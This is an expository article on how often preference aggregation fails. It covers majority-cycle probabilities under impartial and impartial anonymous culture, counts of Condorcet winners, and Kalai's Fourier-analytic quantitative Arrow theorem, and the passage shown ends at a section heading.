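# Quantitative Arrow and Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorems: how often preference aggregation fails

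## What Arrow and Gibbard–Satterthwaite prove, and what they leave unmeasured

Social choice theory studies rules that turn many people's preferences into one collective decision. Its two best-known results are Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem of 1950, which concerns rules that produce a group ranking, and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, from the 1970s, which concerns rules that pick a single winner. Each proves that every rule in a very broad class, except some that hardly anyone would accept, fails for at least one combination of preferences. Neither theorem shows how common such combinations are, which is a harder question. Work on special cases of that question dates back to 1952, theorems covering whole classes of rules followed from 2002 onwards, and other researchers have looked for the failures in real ballots.

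Each of n voters ranks k alternatives from best to worst, without ties. A profile is the full list of rankings, one per voter. There are k! possible rankings, so there are (k!)ⁿ possible profiles, or 6ⁿ when there are three alternatives. The same problem also arises outside elections. *A Phase Transition in Arrow's Theorem* (Koehler and Mossel, 2020) mentions the example of merging search results from different experts.

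### A cycle among three voters

The obvious way to compare two alternatives is by majority: A beats B if more voters rank A above B than the other way round. An alternative that beats every other one in these head-to-head votes is a Condorcet winner, after the Marquis de Condorcet, who showed in 1785 that there may not be one. Three voters are enough:

- Voter 1: A, B, C
- Voter 2: B, C, A
- Voter 3: C, A, B

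Voters 1 and 3 put A above B, voters 1 and 2 put B above C, and voters 2 and 3 put C above A. These majority preferences form a majority cycle, even though each voter's ranking is consistent. Whichever alternative the group adopts, two of the three voters prefer the same other alternative.

If majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, a group that votes on proposals two at a time may never notice the cycle. When A meets B first, A wins and then loses to C. Under any order, the alternative that enters last wins, so whoever chooses the order determines the result. In *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare*, Arrow thought that then-recent proposals in the US Congress for federal aid to education showed this pattern. The alternatives were no aid, aid to public schools only, and aid to both public and parochial schools.

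### Arrow's theorem

Arrow asked whether some other way of settling pairs would do better than majority rule. His theorem concerns three requirements on a rule that accepts every possible profile and returns a group preference for each pair of alternatives. Transitivity means that if the group prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C, so its preferences always form a ranking. Unanimity means that if every voter ranks A above B, so does the group. Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) means that the group's preference between A and B depends only on how each voter ranks A against B, not on where anyone places C.

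With three or more alternatives, only dictatorships meet all three requirements, where a dictatorship is a rule under which the group's ranking is always that of one fixed voter.

Majority rule with an odd number of voters, which rules out ties, satisfies unanimity and IIA and has no dictator, so it must violate transitivity on some profile, as it does in the three-voter cycle. Arrow showed that any other rule that decides each pair separately, respects unanimity and has no dictator also produces a cycle on some profile, even if it gives some voters extra weight or decides each pair through an electoral college. Such a profile is usually called a paradox, and a majority cycle is the special case in which the rule is majority voting.

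Statements of Arrow's theorem differ. Arrow allowed voters to be indifferent between alternatives, and he derived unanimity from two other conditions instead of assuming it. *A Quantitative Arrow Theorem* (Mossel 2018) uses strict rankings, as this section does, and also counts as a dictatorship the rule that always reverses one voter's ranking. Unanimity excludes that rule, along with rules that always rank a fixed alternative first. Later theorems drop unanimity, so their statements must include these rules as exceptions.

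### The Borda count and what IIA forbids

A rule can keep transitivity by giving up IIA. The Borda count, named after the eighteenth-century French scholar Jean-Charles de Borda, does this. With k alternatives, an alternative gets k points for each first place on a ballot, k − 1 for each second place, and so on down to one point for each last place. The rule ranks the alternatives by their total points, so the ranking is always transitive.

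The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives a small example using the Borda count. Voter 1 ranks four alternatives A, B, C, D, and voters 2 and 3 both rank them B, A, C, D. With 4 points for first place down to 1 for last, B wins with 11 points to A's 10. If voter 1 instead submits A, C, D, B, then B drops to 9 points and A wins with 10. Every voter still ranks A and B in the same order as before, but the group's ranking of the two has reversed, which violates IIA. Voter 1 has also manipulated the result successfully, since they preferred A to B all along.

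Whether IIA should be a requirement is disputed. Arrow defended it with the case of a candidate who dies after the ballots are in. He thought the choice among the survivors should not depend on where voters had ranked the dead candidate, but under a points system it can. In his example, two voters rank X, Y, Z, W and a third ranks Z, W, X, Y. X wins, but if Y is removed, X ties with Z, even though all three voters place Y below X. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this example does not quite fit IIA, because a death shortens the list of alternatives without changing anyone's preferences, whereas IIA compares two preference profiles over the same list.

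The political theorist Gerry Mackie has a more substantive objection to IIA, which the encyclopedia illustrates with the 2000 US presidential election. IIA requires the group's ranking of Gore and Bush to ignore what voters thought of Nader, although he was on the ballot and hardly irrelevant in the ordinary sense. Iain McLean defends the condition on other grounds, writing, "Take out [I] and you have gross manipulability". Violating IIA is therefore less clearly a fault than producing a cycle, and much of the case against violating it rests on the tactical voting that this makes possible.

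### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

Often a group needs only a winner, so transitivity is no longer at issue, but voters may still have reason to vote dishonestly. Suppose three voters choose among A, B and C by plurality, where the alternative with the most first places wins and ties go to the earlier letter of the alphabet. Voter 1 puts A first, voter 2 puts B first, and voter 3's true ranking is C, B, A. If voter 3 votes honestly, all three alternatives tie and A, voter 3's last choice, wins. If voter 3 puts B first instead, B wins. Conitzer and Walsh, in *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, use this example to introduce manipulation, which in this literature means submitting a false ranking to get an outcome one truly prefers. They add that one may well disagree that such voting is manipulative in the everyday sense. A profile is manipulable if at least one voter could gain in this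 way.

*Manipulation of Voting Schemes* (Gibbard, 1973) confirmed an existing conjecture that manipulation is possible in every nontrivial voting system that doesn't involve chance. Mark Satterthwaite published his proof in 1975. *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives* (Friedgut, Kalai and colleagues, 2011) starts from the usual statement of the theorem, that any rule that can elect at least three different alternatives and is not a dictatorship is manipulable on some profile. A dictatorship here is a rule that always elects one fixed voter's favourite among the alternatives that can win.

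The result depends on having at least three alternatives. In a straight majority vote between two, a voter can lie only by voting for the one they like less, which never helps. With a third alternative, a voter may have to choose, as voter 3 did, between supporting a hopeless favourite and blocking the worst outcome. Redesigning the ballot doesn't solve the problem, because Gibbard proved the result for "game forms", meaning any procedure in which people choose actions and the actions fix an outcome. Only trivial game forms guarantee each participant, whatever their preferences, a strategy that is best regardless of what the others do. Conitzer and Walsh report a 1977 theorem of Gibbard's that covers randomised rules. If lying never helps under such a rule, it must be a lottery over rules in which at most one ballot counts and rules in which at most two alternatives can win.

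### Three different failures

Majority cycles, breaches of IIA and profitable misreports are distinct phenomena. A majority cycle depends only on the voters' rankings, so it exists whatever rule the group uses. On the three-voter profile above, the Borda count gives a three-way tie and a tie-break would produce a winner, but the majority preferences still form a cycle. A breach of IIA is a property of a rule, and demonstrating one requires two profiles. A profitable misreport requires a rule, a profile of true rankings, and a voter who gets a better outcome by misreporting their ranking.

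Majority cycles, violations of IIA and opportunities to gain by lying do not always occur together. In the Borda example, voter 1's change violates IIA and gets that voter a better result, but there is no majority cycle, and B beats A, C and D by majority both before and after the change. Under a dictatorship, the three-voter profile still has its majority cycle, but the rule satisfies IIA and nobody gains by lying. A violation of IIA may also give no voter a reason to lie, for instance when it changes the order of the losers but not the winner. Proofs of Gibbard–Satterthwaite link vulnerability to strategic voting with violations of IIA, but the frequency of one failure cannot be inferred from that of another.

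A failure rate is of little use until one knows which failure it counts. The quantitative versions of Arrow's theorem assume IIA and give a lower bound on how often paradoxes occur. The Borda count never produces a paradox in this sense, so those theorems don't show how often moving C changes whether it ranks A above B. Similarly, a survey that finds no majority cycles is not evidence that voters under plurality rule had nothing to gain from misreporting their preferences.

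### One bad profile out of 6ⁿ

Arrow was explicit that he had proved only that preference aggregation can fail. He wrote of the three-voter example that "the paradox need not occur", but that some patterns of preference produce it. He thought this possibility made a method unsatisfactory unless one could rule out those patterns in advance. That standard is severe, since most people would accept a voting rule that fails once in a billion elections.

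Arrow's theorem does not exclude such a rule. With three alternatives and n voters, it guarantees only that at least one of the 6ⁿ profiles is bad. For three voters, that is one profile in 216, but majority rule produces a cycle in 12 of the 216, or about 5.6%. Six of these profiles assign the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB to the three voters in some order, and the other six do the same with the rankings that make the reverse cycle. For 100 voters, the guarantee is one profile in 6¹⁰⁰, a probability of about 10⁻⁷⁸ if all profiles are equally likely. Mossel gives the general lower bound as (k!)⁻ⁿ for k alternatives and remarks that, if the true probability were that small, one could argue that Arrow's theorem does not hold in practice.

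The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem also leaves open how often a rule can be manipulated, and for some rules the opportunity is extremely rare. With 100 voters and three alternatives, one such rule elects voter 1's favourite unless the other 99 voters all rank the same alternative first, in which case it elects that alternative. This rule is not a dictatorship, and any of the three alternatives can win, so by the theorem it must be manipulable at some profile. Manipulation requires 98 of the other 99 voters to rank the same alternative first, say B, while voter 1 ranks A first and the remaining voter ranks C, B, A in that order. The remaining voter can then get B instead of A by ranking B first. If all profiles are equally likely, the probability of such a profile, counting every relabelling of the alternatives, is 99/3⁹⁹, or about 6 × 10⁻⁴⁶.

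The rule is effectively a dictatorship. Friedgut and colleagues note that rules very close to a dictatorship may have very few manipulable profiles, though all the prominent voting rules are far from dictatorships. A quantitative theorem therefore has to exclude near-dictatorships as well as dictatorships. For both theorems, it turned out that none of the remaining rules can fail as rarely as this one, under stated assumptions about how people vote.

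### Why a frequency needs a model of voters

Those assumptions cannot be avoided, since even treating all profiles as equally likely is a model of voters. In this model, called impartial culture, each voter independently picks one of the k! rankings with equal probability. This makes the mathematics tractable, because the probability of a failure is the share of profiles on which it occurs. But the model describes real electorates poorly, since no candidate is more popular than any other and no voter's opinion depends on a neighbour's. Koehler and Mossel object to the independence in particular, because people influence one another directly and through the media and polls.

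Arrow needed no probability model of how people vote, because a single profile where aggregation fails was enough to prove his theorem. Measuring how often aggregation fails requires such a model, and the choice of model can put the frequency anywhere from zero to one. Koehler and Mossel point out that a paradox is impossible if all voters vote identically. Similarly, Friedgut and colleagues note that for any voting rule, one can choose a distribution that includes only non-manipulable profiles. At the other extreme, an electorate that always splits equally among the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB has a majority cycle every time.

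Single-peaked preferences are a less artificial case. The alternatives lie along a line, such as the left–right spectrum or a range of tax rates, and on either side of their favourite, voters prefer closer alternatives to more distant ones. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that with an odd number of voters, majority rule then always yields a ranking, with the median voter's favourite at the top. Conitzer and Walsh note that electing that alternative also gives nobody a reason to lie. An electorate with exactly these preferences could escape both theorems, and one that nearly has them may have far fewer cycles than impartial culture would predict.

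Real ballots and surveys remove the need for an invented distribution of preferences, but a count from them holds only for those voters and alternatives, and applying it to the next election again requires an assumption. Ballots also record only what people chose to report. If a third candidate's supporters voted for someone else to avoid wasting their votes, nobody can tell from the ballots how popular that candidate was, and a cycle in the true preferences may not appear in them.

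## Counting majority cycles from 1952 on

The oldest of these frequencies concerns majority rule under impartial culture. In June 1952 Arrow lectured in Paris, at an economics institute where the mathematician G.-Th. Guilbaud was an assistant head. The journal issue that carried the lecture also carried an 83-page paper by Guilbaud on theories of collective choice from Rousseau to Arrow. According to Monjardet, in *Liminary on Guilbaud's 1952 paper*, English-speaking readers cited it mainly for one formula. It gives the probability of a majority cycle among three alternatives as the number of voters grows without limit:

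1 − (3/π) arccos(1/√3) = 0.0877…

Guilbaud's only explanation was that it followed "by the means of the usual methods".

### From three voters to very many

With three voters, 12 of the 216 profiles are cyclic, or 5.56%. No other profile can produce a cycle, because a cycle needs three majorities of at least two votes each, and a consistent ranking can supply at most two of those six votes.

The rate rises with the size of the electorate, but not by much. Harrison-Trainor (2020), in *An Analysis of Random Elections with Large Numbers of Voters*, collects values that several researchers calculated from the late 1960s onwards: 6.94% for five voters, 7.50% for seven, 7.98% for eleven and 8.20% for fifteen.

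To find where this levels off, describe each voter by three numbers. Let X be +1 if the voter ranks A above B and −1 otherwise. Let Y do the same for B above C, and Z for C above A. Under impartial culture each number is +1 or −1 with equal probability, but the three are not independent. They can't all be +1 or all be −1, since either would make the voter's own preferences cyclic, so X + Y + Z is always +1 or −1. Squaring the sum gives

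3 + 2(XY + YZ + ZX) = 1,

so XY + YZ + ZX equals −1 for every ranking. By symmetry the three products have the same average, which must be −1/3. Since X, Y and Z each have mean 0 and variance 1, this average is also the correlation between any two of them.

The sum of X over all n voters is A's margin over B, and the sums of Y and Z are the other two margins. The voters are independent, so each margin has variance n and the correlations stay at −1/3. By the central limit theorem, the margins divided by √n approach three Gaussian variables with the same correlations. A majority cycle occurs when all three margins have the same sign.

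The last step needs a standard formula. Two Gaussian variables with mean 0 and correlation ρ are both positive with probability 1/4 + arcsin(ρ)/2π, which for ρ = −1/3 is about 0.1959. Call p the probability that all three margins are positive. It is also the probability that none is, because reversing every ballot flips every sign. Inclusion–exclusion then gives

p = 1 − 3 × 1/2 + 3 × 0.1959 − p,

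and so 2p = 0.0877. This is the probability of a cycle in either direction, 8.77%. In closed form it is 1/4 − (3/2π) arcsin(1/3), which equals Guilbaud's expression.

The 1/4 in that formula is the rate that three independent margins would produce, since two of the eight possible sign patterns are cycles. The actual rate is almost two thirds lower because each voter's preferences are consistent. Since X + Y + Z is always +1 or −1, the three margins around a cycle typically add up to about √n, whereas independent margins would reach about √(3n). Harrison-Trainor shows that, for any number of alternatives, more cyclic sets of margins are less likely than less cyclic sets of the same overall size.

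Niemi and Weisberg, and separately Garman and Kamien, made the connection with Gaussian variables in 1968. Krishnamoorthy and Raghavachari later proved it rigorously in *Condorcet Winner Probabilities*, including for even numbers of voters. Ties are possible when the number of voters n is even, but the probability that a given pair ties is at most about √(2/πn), or 8% for 100 voters and 0.08% for a million. Caizergues, Durand and colleagues (2025), in *Probability of a Condorcet Winner for Large Electorates*, calculated how fast the probability converges to its limit. In general the error shrinks like 1/√n, with a coefficient that depends only on whether n is odd or even. For odd n, the values quoted above converge faster, roughly like 1/n.

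So 8.77% is a good approximation even for fairly small committees, provided their members rank at random. Random ranking leaves an electorate nearly tied on every pair of alternatives, with a typical margin of about a thousand votes among a million voters. Koehler and Mossel have since generalised the formula to voters who influence one another.

### When every tally is equally likely

Much of the literature uses a second model, the impartial anonymous culture, in which every possible tally is equally likely. A tally gives the number of voters with each ranking, without identifying them. With three alternatives there are six rankings, so n voters can produce (n+1)(n+2)(n+3)(n+4)(n+5)/120 different tallies.

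For three voters there are 56 tallies. Six are unanimous, 30 have two voters on one ranking and one on another, and 20 have three different rankings. Two of those 20 give a cycle, so the rate is 2/56, or 3.6%, compared with 5.6% under impartial culture. The rates differ because only one profile produces a given unanimous tally, but six produce a given tally of three different rankings. Impartial culture therefore makes each cyclic tally six times as likely as each unanimous one, while the impartial anonymous culture makes them equally likely.

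The gap persists in large electorates. Wilson and Pritchard (2012), in *Probability Calculations Under the IAC Hypothesis*, treat the problem as one of computing volumes. When n is large, a tally is in effect a point in the space of six non-negative shares that add up to 1. Using software to compute these volumes, they find that A beats both B and C in 5/16 of this space. B and C each beat both rivals in another 5/16, which leaves 1/16, or 6.25%, for cycles, a result that had already been known for decades.

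A short argument confirms the 5/16. To pick a point uniformly from this space, one can draw six independent exponential waiting times with the same mean and divide each by their sum. The division doesn't affect who beats whom. Write T(ABC) for the time assigned to the ranking ABC, and so on. Then A beats both rivals exactly when

T(ABC) + T(ACB) > T(BCA) + T(CBA) + |T(BAC) − T(CAB)|.

The absolute difference of two such times is also exponential with the same mean, so A wins if the sum of two waits is greater than the sum of three others. The three waits can be treated as the gaps between events in a stream X, and the two waits as the gaps in a stream Y with the same average rate. A then wins if the third event in X comes before the second event in Y, which happens when at least three of the first four events overall come from X. Each event is equally likely to come from either stream, so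 the probability is (4 + 1)/16 = 5/16.

Caizergues and colleagues classify the impartial anonymous culture as a model without independent voters, but add that, by de Finetti's theorem, one can treat voters in such symmetric models as independent once a hidden variable is fixed. Here the hidden variable is a set of six probabilities, one per ranking. The model is equivalent to drawing this set uniformly at random and then having each voter independently pick a ranking with those probabilities. So 1/16 is the share of all such sets that give a large electorate a majority cycle. Impartial culture corresponds to the set in which all six probabilities equal 1/6.

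So the two figures shouldn't be read as rival estimates of one quantity. In a large electorate under impartial culture, a cycle rests on margins of around √n votes, and a slight general leaning towards one alternative would usually break it. Under the impartial anonymous culture, the margins are typically a sizeable fraction of the electorate, so a cycle is much harder to break. Neither model was fitted to data, and both are popular largely because they are tractable. Wilson and Pritchard quote a survey by Gehrlein and Lepelley, who thought that probably more than half of probability studies in social choice had used these two models to study Condorcet's paradox and how often voting rules elect the Condorcet winner.

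Cycles can be more frequent than either figure. Suppose each voter's ranking is ABC, BCA or CAB, each with probability 1/3. Three voters then form a cycle whenever their rankings all differ, which happens in 6 cases out of 27, or 22.2%. With more voters, a Condorcet winner exists only if one of the three rankings has more than half the votes, and the probability of that tends to zero as the electorate grows. Krishnamoorthy and Raghavachari argued that this distribution, extended to k alternatives, minimizes the probability of a Condorcet winner when voters draw their rankings independently from a common distribution. Sauermann (2022), in *On the probability of a Condorcet winner among a large number of alternatives*, proved this for odd numbers of voters. The result refutes a claim by William Gehrlein, who wrote the standard book on the subject, that a Condorcet winner is least likely when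 preferences are evenly balanced, as in impartial culture.

### More alternatives, fewer winners

Adding alternatives has a much larger effect than adding voters. The table shows the probability that no Condorcet winner exists under impartial culture, using values collected by Harrison-Trainor.

| Alternatives (k) | 3 voters | 5 voters | Unlimited voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.6% | 6.9% | 8.8% |
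| 4 | 11.1% | 13.9% | 17.5% |
| 5 | 16.0% | 20.0% | 25.1% |
| 6 | 20.2% | 25.1% | 31.5% |
| 7 | 23.9% | 29.6% | 36.9% |
| 8 | 27.1% | 33.4% | 41.5% |

With ten alternatives and unlimited voters the figure is 48.9%, so a Condorcet winner is about as likely as not.

For any odd number of voters, the probability that no alternative beats all the others is exactly twice as high with four alternatives as with three. Let q be the probability that A beats two given rivals, and r the probability that A beats three. By symmetry, r is also the probability that A loses to all three, so inclusion–exclusion gives 2r = 1 − 3/2 + 3q. The probability of no winner is 1 − 3q with three alternatives and 1 − 4r with four, and substituting for r gives 1 − 4r = 2(1 − 3q).

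For larger k the calculation reduces to a single integral. A voter who ranks A above B also ranks A above C with probability 2/3, so A's margins over its various rivals have a correlation of +1/3. One can split each margin into a shared part, roughly A's overall standing, and a separate part for each rival. Once the shared part t is fixed, A's contests are independent of one another. With unlimited voters the probability that a Condorcet winner exists is therefore

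k ∫ Φ(t)^(k−1) · e^(−t²)/√π dt,

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable is below t and the integral runs over all real t. Krishnamoorthy and Raghavachari used this formula to prove that the probability falls with every alternative added. They also gave a simple proof that it tends to zero, which Robert May had shown in 1971.

The results above let the number of voters go to infinity first. For a small group with many options, such as Sauermann's example of a few friends choosing among a long list of holiday rentals, the number of voters is instead fixed while the number of alternatives, k, grows. Garman and Kamien, and DeMeyer and Plott, calculated small cases and conjectured that for any fixed number of voters, the probability of a Condorcet winner tends to zero as k grows. May proved the conjecture in the same 1971 paper, with an upper bound that falls like 1/√k.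 For three voters, May also found the exact leading term, about 2.78/√k, which gives a probability of about 28% with 100 alternatives and 2.8% with 10,000.

For more than three voters even the order of magnitude stayed open for about fifty years. Sauermann settled it for every fixed odd n of at least three, where the probability is close to a constant times

k^(−(n−1)/(n+1)).

The exponent is −1/2 for three voters, −2/3 for five and −3/4 for seven, and it approaches −1 as the number of voters grows. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) shows that the same rate holds, up to logarithmic factors, when some alternatives are more popular than others.

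A rough argument shows where the exponent comes from. If every voter gives each alternative a random number between 0 and 1 and ranks the alternatives from lowest number to highest, the rankings are uniformly random. With three voters, a rival beats alternative A if it gets a lower number than A from at least two of them. If A's three numbers are all about x, each rival does so with probability of order x². For A to beat all k − 1 rivals, x² can't be much more than 1/k, so A needs to be in roughly the top 1/√k of each voter's ranking. This has probability about k^(−3/2), and any of the k alternatives could be the one that beats all the others, so the probability that such an alternative exists is about k^(−1/2). With n voters, a rival needs (n+1)/2 lower numbers, and the same steps give Sauermann's exponent.

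Pittel (2025), in *On likelihood of a Condorcet winner for uniformly random and independent voter preferences*, let both numbers grow together. If n is much larger than k⁴, the probability of a Condorcet winner is at most of order

√(log k) · log log k / k + k²/√n,

which tends to zero. The condition is demanding, since 100 alternatives would require far more than 100 million voters, and Pittel leaves open whether a weaker one would do.

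Sauermann doesn't expect real groups of friends to fail this often, because some rentals are better than others and people who like the beach tend to rank all the beach houses highly. The rates apply to rankings with neither pattern.

### A winner can sit above a cycle

Most of this section has used "no Condorcet winner" and "a majority cycle" interchangeably, but they are equivalent only for three alternatives and without ties. Two voters can never produce a majority cycle, because they would have to agree on each of its steps. But with three alternatives, they have a Condorcet winner only if they share a favourite, which happens one time in three. In the other two thirds of cases, ties prevent any alternative from beating both others. When n is odd there are no ties, so if none of three alternatives beats both others, each must win once and lose once, which is a cycle.

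With four alternatives, A may beat B, C and D while those three form a cycle among themselves. A is then a Condorcet winner, but majority rule still yields no complete ranking. Harrison-Trainor gives the probabilities for unlimited voters under impartial culture:

- The majority preferences form a complete ranking in 73.95% of cases.
- A Condorcet winner sits above a cycle of the other three in 8.50%.
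- Three alternatives form a cycle and all beat the fourth in another 8.50%.
- All four alternatives belong to a single cycle in 9.05%.

Majority voting therefore fails to produce a winner in 17.5% of cases and a ranking in 26.0%. With five alternatives, the figures are 25.1% and 47.3%. Arrow's theorem is about rankings, so the larger figure in each pair is the rate of paradoxes in the theorem's sense.

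Even so, majority results from random rankings form a ranking much more often than random pairwise results would. Four alternatives allow 64 combinations of pairwise results, of which 24 are rankings, so if all combinations were equally likely, a ranking would occur only 37.5% of the time. With random rankings, each of those 24 is about eight times as likely as each combination in which all four alternatives form a cycle. Harrison-Trainor conjectures that combinations closer to a ranking, by a measure based on how many rivals each alternative beats, are more likely, and has checked this for up to five alternatives.

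With unlimited voters and k alternatives, the probability of a Condorcet winner falls roughly like 1/k, apart from logarithmic factors, while the probability of a complete ranking falls at least exponentially. The exponential bound comes from dividing the alternatives into separate groups of three. Under impartial culture, the order within one group is independent of the order within another, and each group avoids a cycle with probability 0.9123. The whole set can be free of cycles only if every group is, so the probability of a complete ranking is below 40% with 30 alternatives and below 5% with 100.

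## 2002: a Fourier formula for the probability of a paradox

Guilbaud's 8.77% holds only for majority rule, and another rule that decides each pair of alternatives separately might produce far fewer cycles. In *A Fourier-theoretic perspective on the Condorcet paradox and Arrow's theorem* (2002), the mathematician Gil Kalai found a formula for the probability of a paradox under impartial culture for any such rule on three alternatives. The formula led to the first version of Arrow's theorem that addresses how often paradoxes occur.

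### Three yes/no functions

As in the calculation for majority rule, let the signs xᵢ, yᵢ and zᵢ record whether voter i prefers A to B, B to C and C to A (+1 for yes, −1 for no). The three signs are never all equal.

Under IIA, the group's choice between A and B can depend only on x₁, …, xₙ, so it is a function f of these n signs, equal to +1 if the group puts A above B and −1 if it puts B above A. Similarly, the group's choice between B and C is a function g of the y's, and its choice between C and A is a function h of the z's. The rules that satisfy IIA are exactly the triples (f, g, h) of such functions.

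A paradox occurs exactly when f, g and h have the same value. If all three are +1, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and if all three are −1, the cycle runs the other way. For any three signs a, b and c, the expression

(1 + ab + bc + ca)/4

equals 1 if they all agree and 0 otherwise, because when they disagree one of the products is +1 and the other two are −1. Averaging over random profiles, written E, gives the probability of a paradox:

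P = (1 + E[f(x)g(y)] + E[g(y)h(z)] + E[h(z)f(x)])/4.

If the rule uses the same function for all three pairs, as majority rule does, the three averages are equal and P = 1/4 + (3/4)E[f(x)f(y)]. Mossel's *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation* (2020) derives Guilbaud's number from this expression in a few lines. For general rules, Kalai needed a way to compute the average without knowing f.

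### A voting rule as a polynomial

One can write any function of n signs as a polynomial in which no variable appears squared, since the square of a sign is always 1. O'Donnell (2008), in *Some Topics in Analysis of Boolean Functions*, gives the example of majority rule with three voters:

f(x) = ½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂x₃.

If all three votes are +1, the right-hand side is 3/2 − 1/2 = 1. If exactly one is −1, it is 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. Reversing all the votes reverses the sign of both sides, so the equation also holds in the other cases.

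This polynomial is the Fourier expansion of f. Each set S of voters has one term, which is a coefficient c(S) times the product of the votes in S. The coefficient is the average of f(x) times that product, so it measures how closely the outcome tracks the product. For a single voter i, cᵢ is the probability that the outcome matches voter i's vote minus the probability that it doesn't. For the empty set, the coefficient is the average of f, which measures how far the rule leans towards +1.

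The squares of the coefficients always add up to 1. This follows from squaring the polynomial and averaging over random votes. The left-hand side is 1 because f is always ±1. On the right, the product of two different terms contains at least one voter's sign on its own, which averages to zero, so only the squared coefficients remain. They can therefore be treated as shares of a total weight. Let Wⱼ, the weight at level j, be the sum of c(S)² over all sets S of exactly j voters. Three-voter majority has W₁ = 3/4 and W₃ = 1/4. A dictatorship, f(x) = xᵢ, has W₁ = 1 and no weight at other levels.

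A rule is balanced if each alternative wins each of its pairwise contests with probability 1/2. Then f has average zero and W₀ = 0. Under impartial culture, any rule that satisfies IIA and treats the alternatives alike is balanced.

### Kalai's formula

For a given voter, xᵢ and yᵢ have correlation −1/3, and different voters are independent. Multiply the expansion of f(x) by the expansion of f(y) and average each term. If the two sets of voters differ, some voter again contributes a single sign that averages to zero. If both sets are S, each voter in S contributes a factor of −1/3. The average of f(x)f(y) is therefore the sum of (−1/3)ʲWⱼ over all levels. For a balanced rule with f = g = h,

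P = 1/4 + (3/4) Σⱼ (−1/3)ʲ Wⱼ = 1/4 − W₁/4 + W₂/12 − W₃/36 + …

A dictatorship gives 1/4 − 1/4 = 0, as expected. Three-voter majority gives 1/4 − 3/16 − 1/144 = 1/18, or 5.56%, which matches the count of 12 cyclic profiles out of 216.

The 1/4 at the start is the rate for three independent coin tosses. Weight at odd levels reduces it and weight at even levels raises it, but the effect shrinks by a factor of three with each level, so level 1 matters most. Beyond level 1, the best place to put weight is level 3, where each unit lowers P by 1/36. Even if all of the remaining weight 1 − W₁ is there,

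P ≥ (1 − W₁)/4 − (1 − W₁)/36 = (2/9)(1 − W₁).

The table compares this lower bound with the exact probability for several rules.

| Rule | W₁ | Lower bound | Paradox probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictatorship | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Majority, three voters | 0.75 | 5.56% | 5.56% |
| Majority, unlimited voters | 0.637 | 8.08% | 8.77% |
| Majority of 51 equal states, unlimited voters in each | 0.409 | 13.1% | 14.5% |
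| Odd number of three voters | 0 | 22.2% | 22.2% |
| "Tribes", unlimited voters | 0 | 22.2% | 25% |

In the fourth rule, each state decides by majority and the majority of states decides the pair, roughly as in the US Electoral College. The fifth rule, f(x) = x₁x₂x₃, puts A above B if exactly one or all three voters do. It would be absurd in an election, but all of its weight is at level 3, so it meets the bound exactly. The tribes rule divides the voters into many small groups and puts A above B if at least one group is unanimous for A, with the group size chosen to make the result close to a coin toss. O'Donnell notes that its weight at each level tends to zero, so the probability of a paradox tends to 1/4.

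Tribes is the worst case among balanced rules that are monotone, meaning that a vote moving towards an alternative never hurts it. Keller (2009), in *On The Probability of a Rational Outcome for Generalized Social Welfare Functions*, proved Kalai's conjecture that P is at most 1/4 for these rules. Without monotonicity, P can reach 1/3, for example if f and g follow voter 1 and h reverses voter 1. Kalai had stated that no balanced rule exceeds 1/3, but Keller found the sketched proof insufficient and could prove only an upper bound of 3/8.

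### A tiny paradox probability forces a near-dictator

The bound implies Arrow's theorem for these rules. If P = 0, then W₁ = 1, so f(x) = c₁x₁ + … + cₙxₙ, where the squares of the coefficients add up to 1. Reversing voter i's vote changes this sum by 2|cᵢ|. Since f takes only the values +1 and −1, the change must be 0 or 2, so each cᵢ is 0, +1 or −1. Because their squares add up to 1, exactly one is nonzero. The rule therefore always follows one voter's vote or always reverses it, and unanimity excludes the reversal.

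Shorter proofs of Arrow's theorem exist, but this one still works when P is small but not zero. If P is at most ε, the bound gives W₁ ≥ 1 − (9/2)ε, so almost all the weight is at level 1. The Friedgut–Kalai–Naor theorem, also from 2002, shows that if W₁ ≥ 1 − δ, then f agrees with a single voter, or with the reverse of that voter, on all but a fraction of order δ of the possible votes.

Friedgut, Kalai and Naor (2021), in *FKN, first proof, rewritten*, give a short argument. Let L(x) = c₁x₁ + … + cₙxₙ be the level-1 part of f. The average of f(x)L(x) is W₁, and since f is always ±1, it is at most the average of |L(x)|. Dividing L by √W₁ gives a weighted sum of votes whose squared weights wᵢ² add up to 1, and

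√W₁ ≤ E|w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ|.

When the weight is spread over many voters, the sum is close to a standard Gaussian variable and the right-hand side is about √(2/π), or 0.80. The right-hand side can be near 1 only if one voter has nearly all the weight. By an inequality of König, Schütt and Tomczak-Jaegermann, the right-hand side differs from √(2/π) by at most (1 − √(2/π)) times the largest |wᵢ|. If W₁ ≥ 1 − δ, the largest |wᵢ| must therefore be at least 1 − 5δ. The outcome then matches one voter's vote, or the reverse of that vote, on all but a fraction 3δ of possible combinations of votes.

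O'Donnell quotes a sharper version, which replaces 3δ with δ/2 plus a term of order δ². If a balanced rule produces a paradox on only one profile in a thousand, then δ is 0.45%. On each pair, the rule therefore departs from its near-dictator's preference, or from the reverse of that preference, in at most about 0.23% of profiles. It departs on at least one of the three pairs in at most about 0.7% of profiles.

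Kalai's theorem also allows f, g and h to differ, as long as each is balanced. E[f(x)g(y)] and the other two averages are then each at least −1/3, so P is zero only if all three equal −1/3. This happens only if f, g and h have all their weight at level 1 and share the same coefficients, so the same voter must control all three pairs. In Mossel's statement of the theorem, there is a constant K such that if P is below ε, the rule differs from some dictatorship, possibly a reversed one, on less than a fraction Kε of profiles.

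A balanced rule that is ε-far from every dictatorship has a paradox probability of at least ε/K, where K does not depend on the number of voters n. Arrow's theorem alone gives a lower bound of only 6⁻ⁿ.

### Rules in which nobody has much influence

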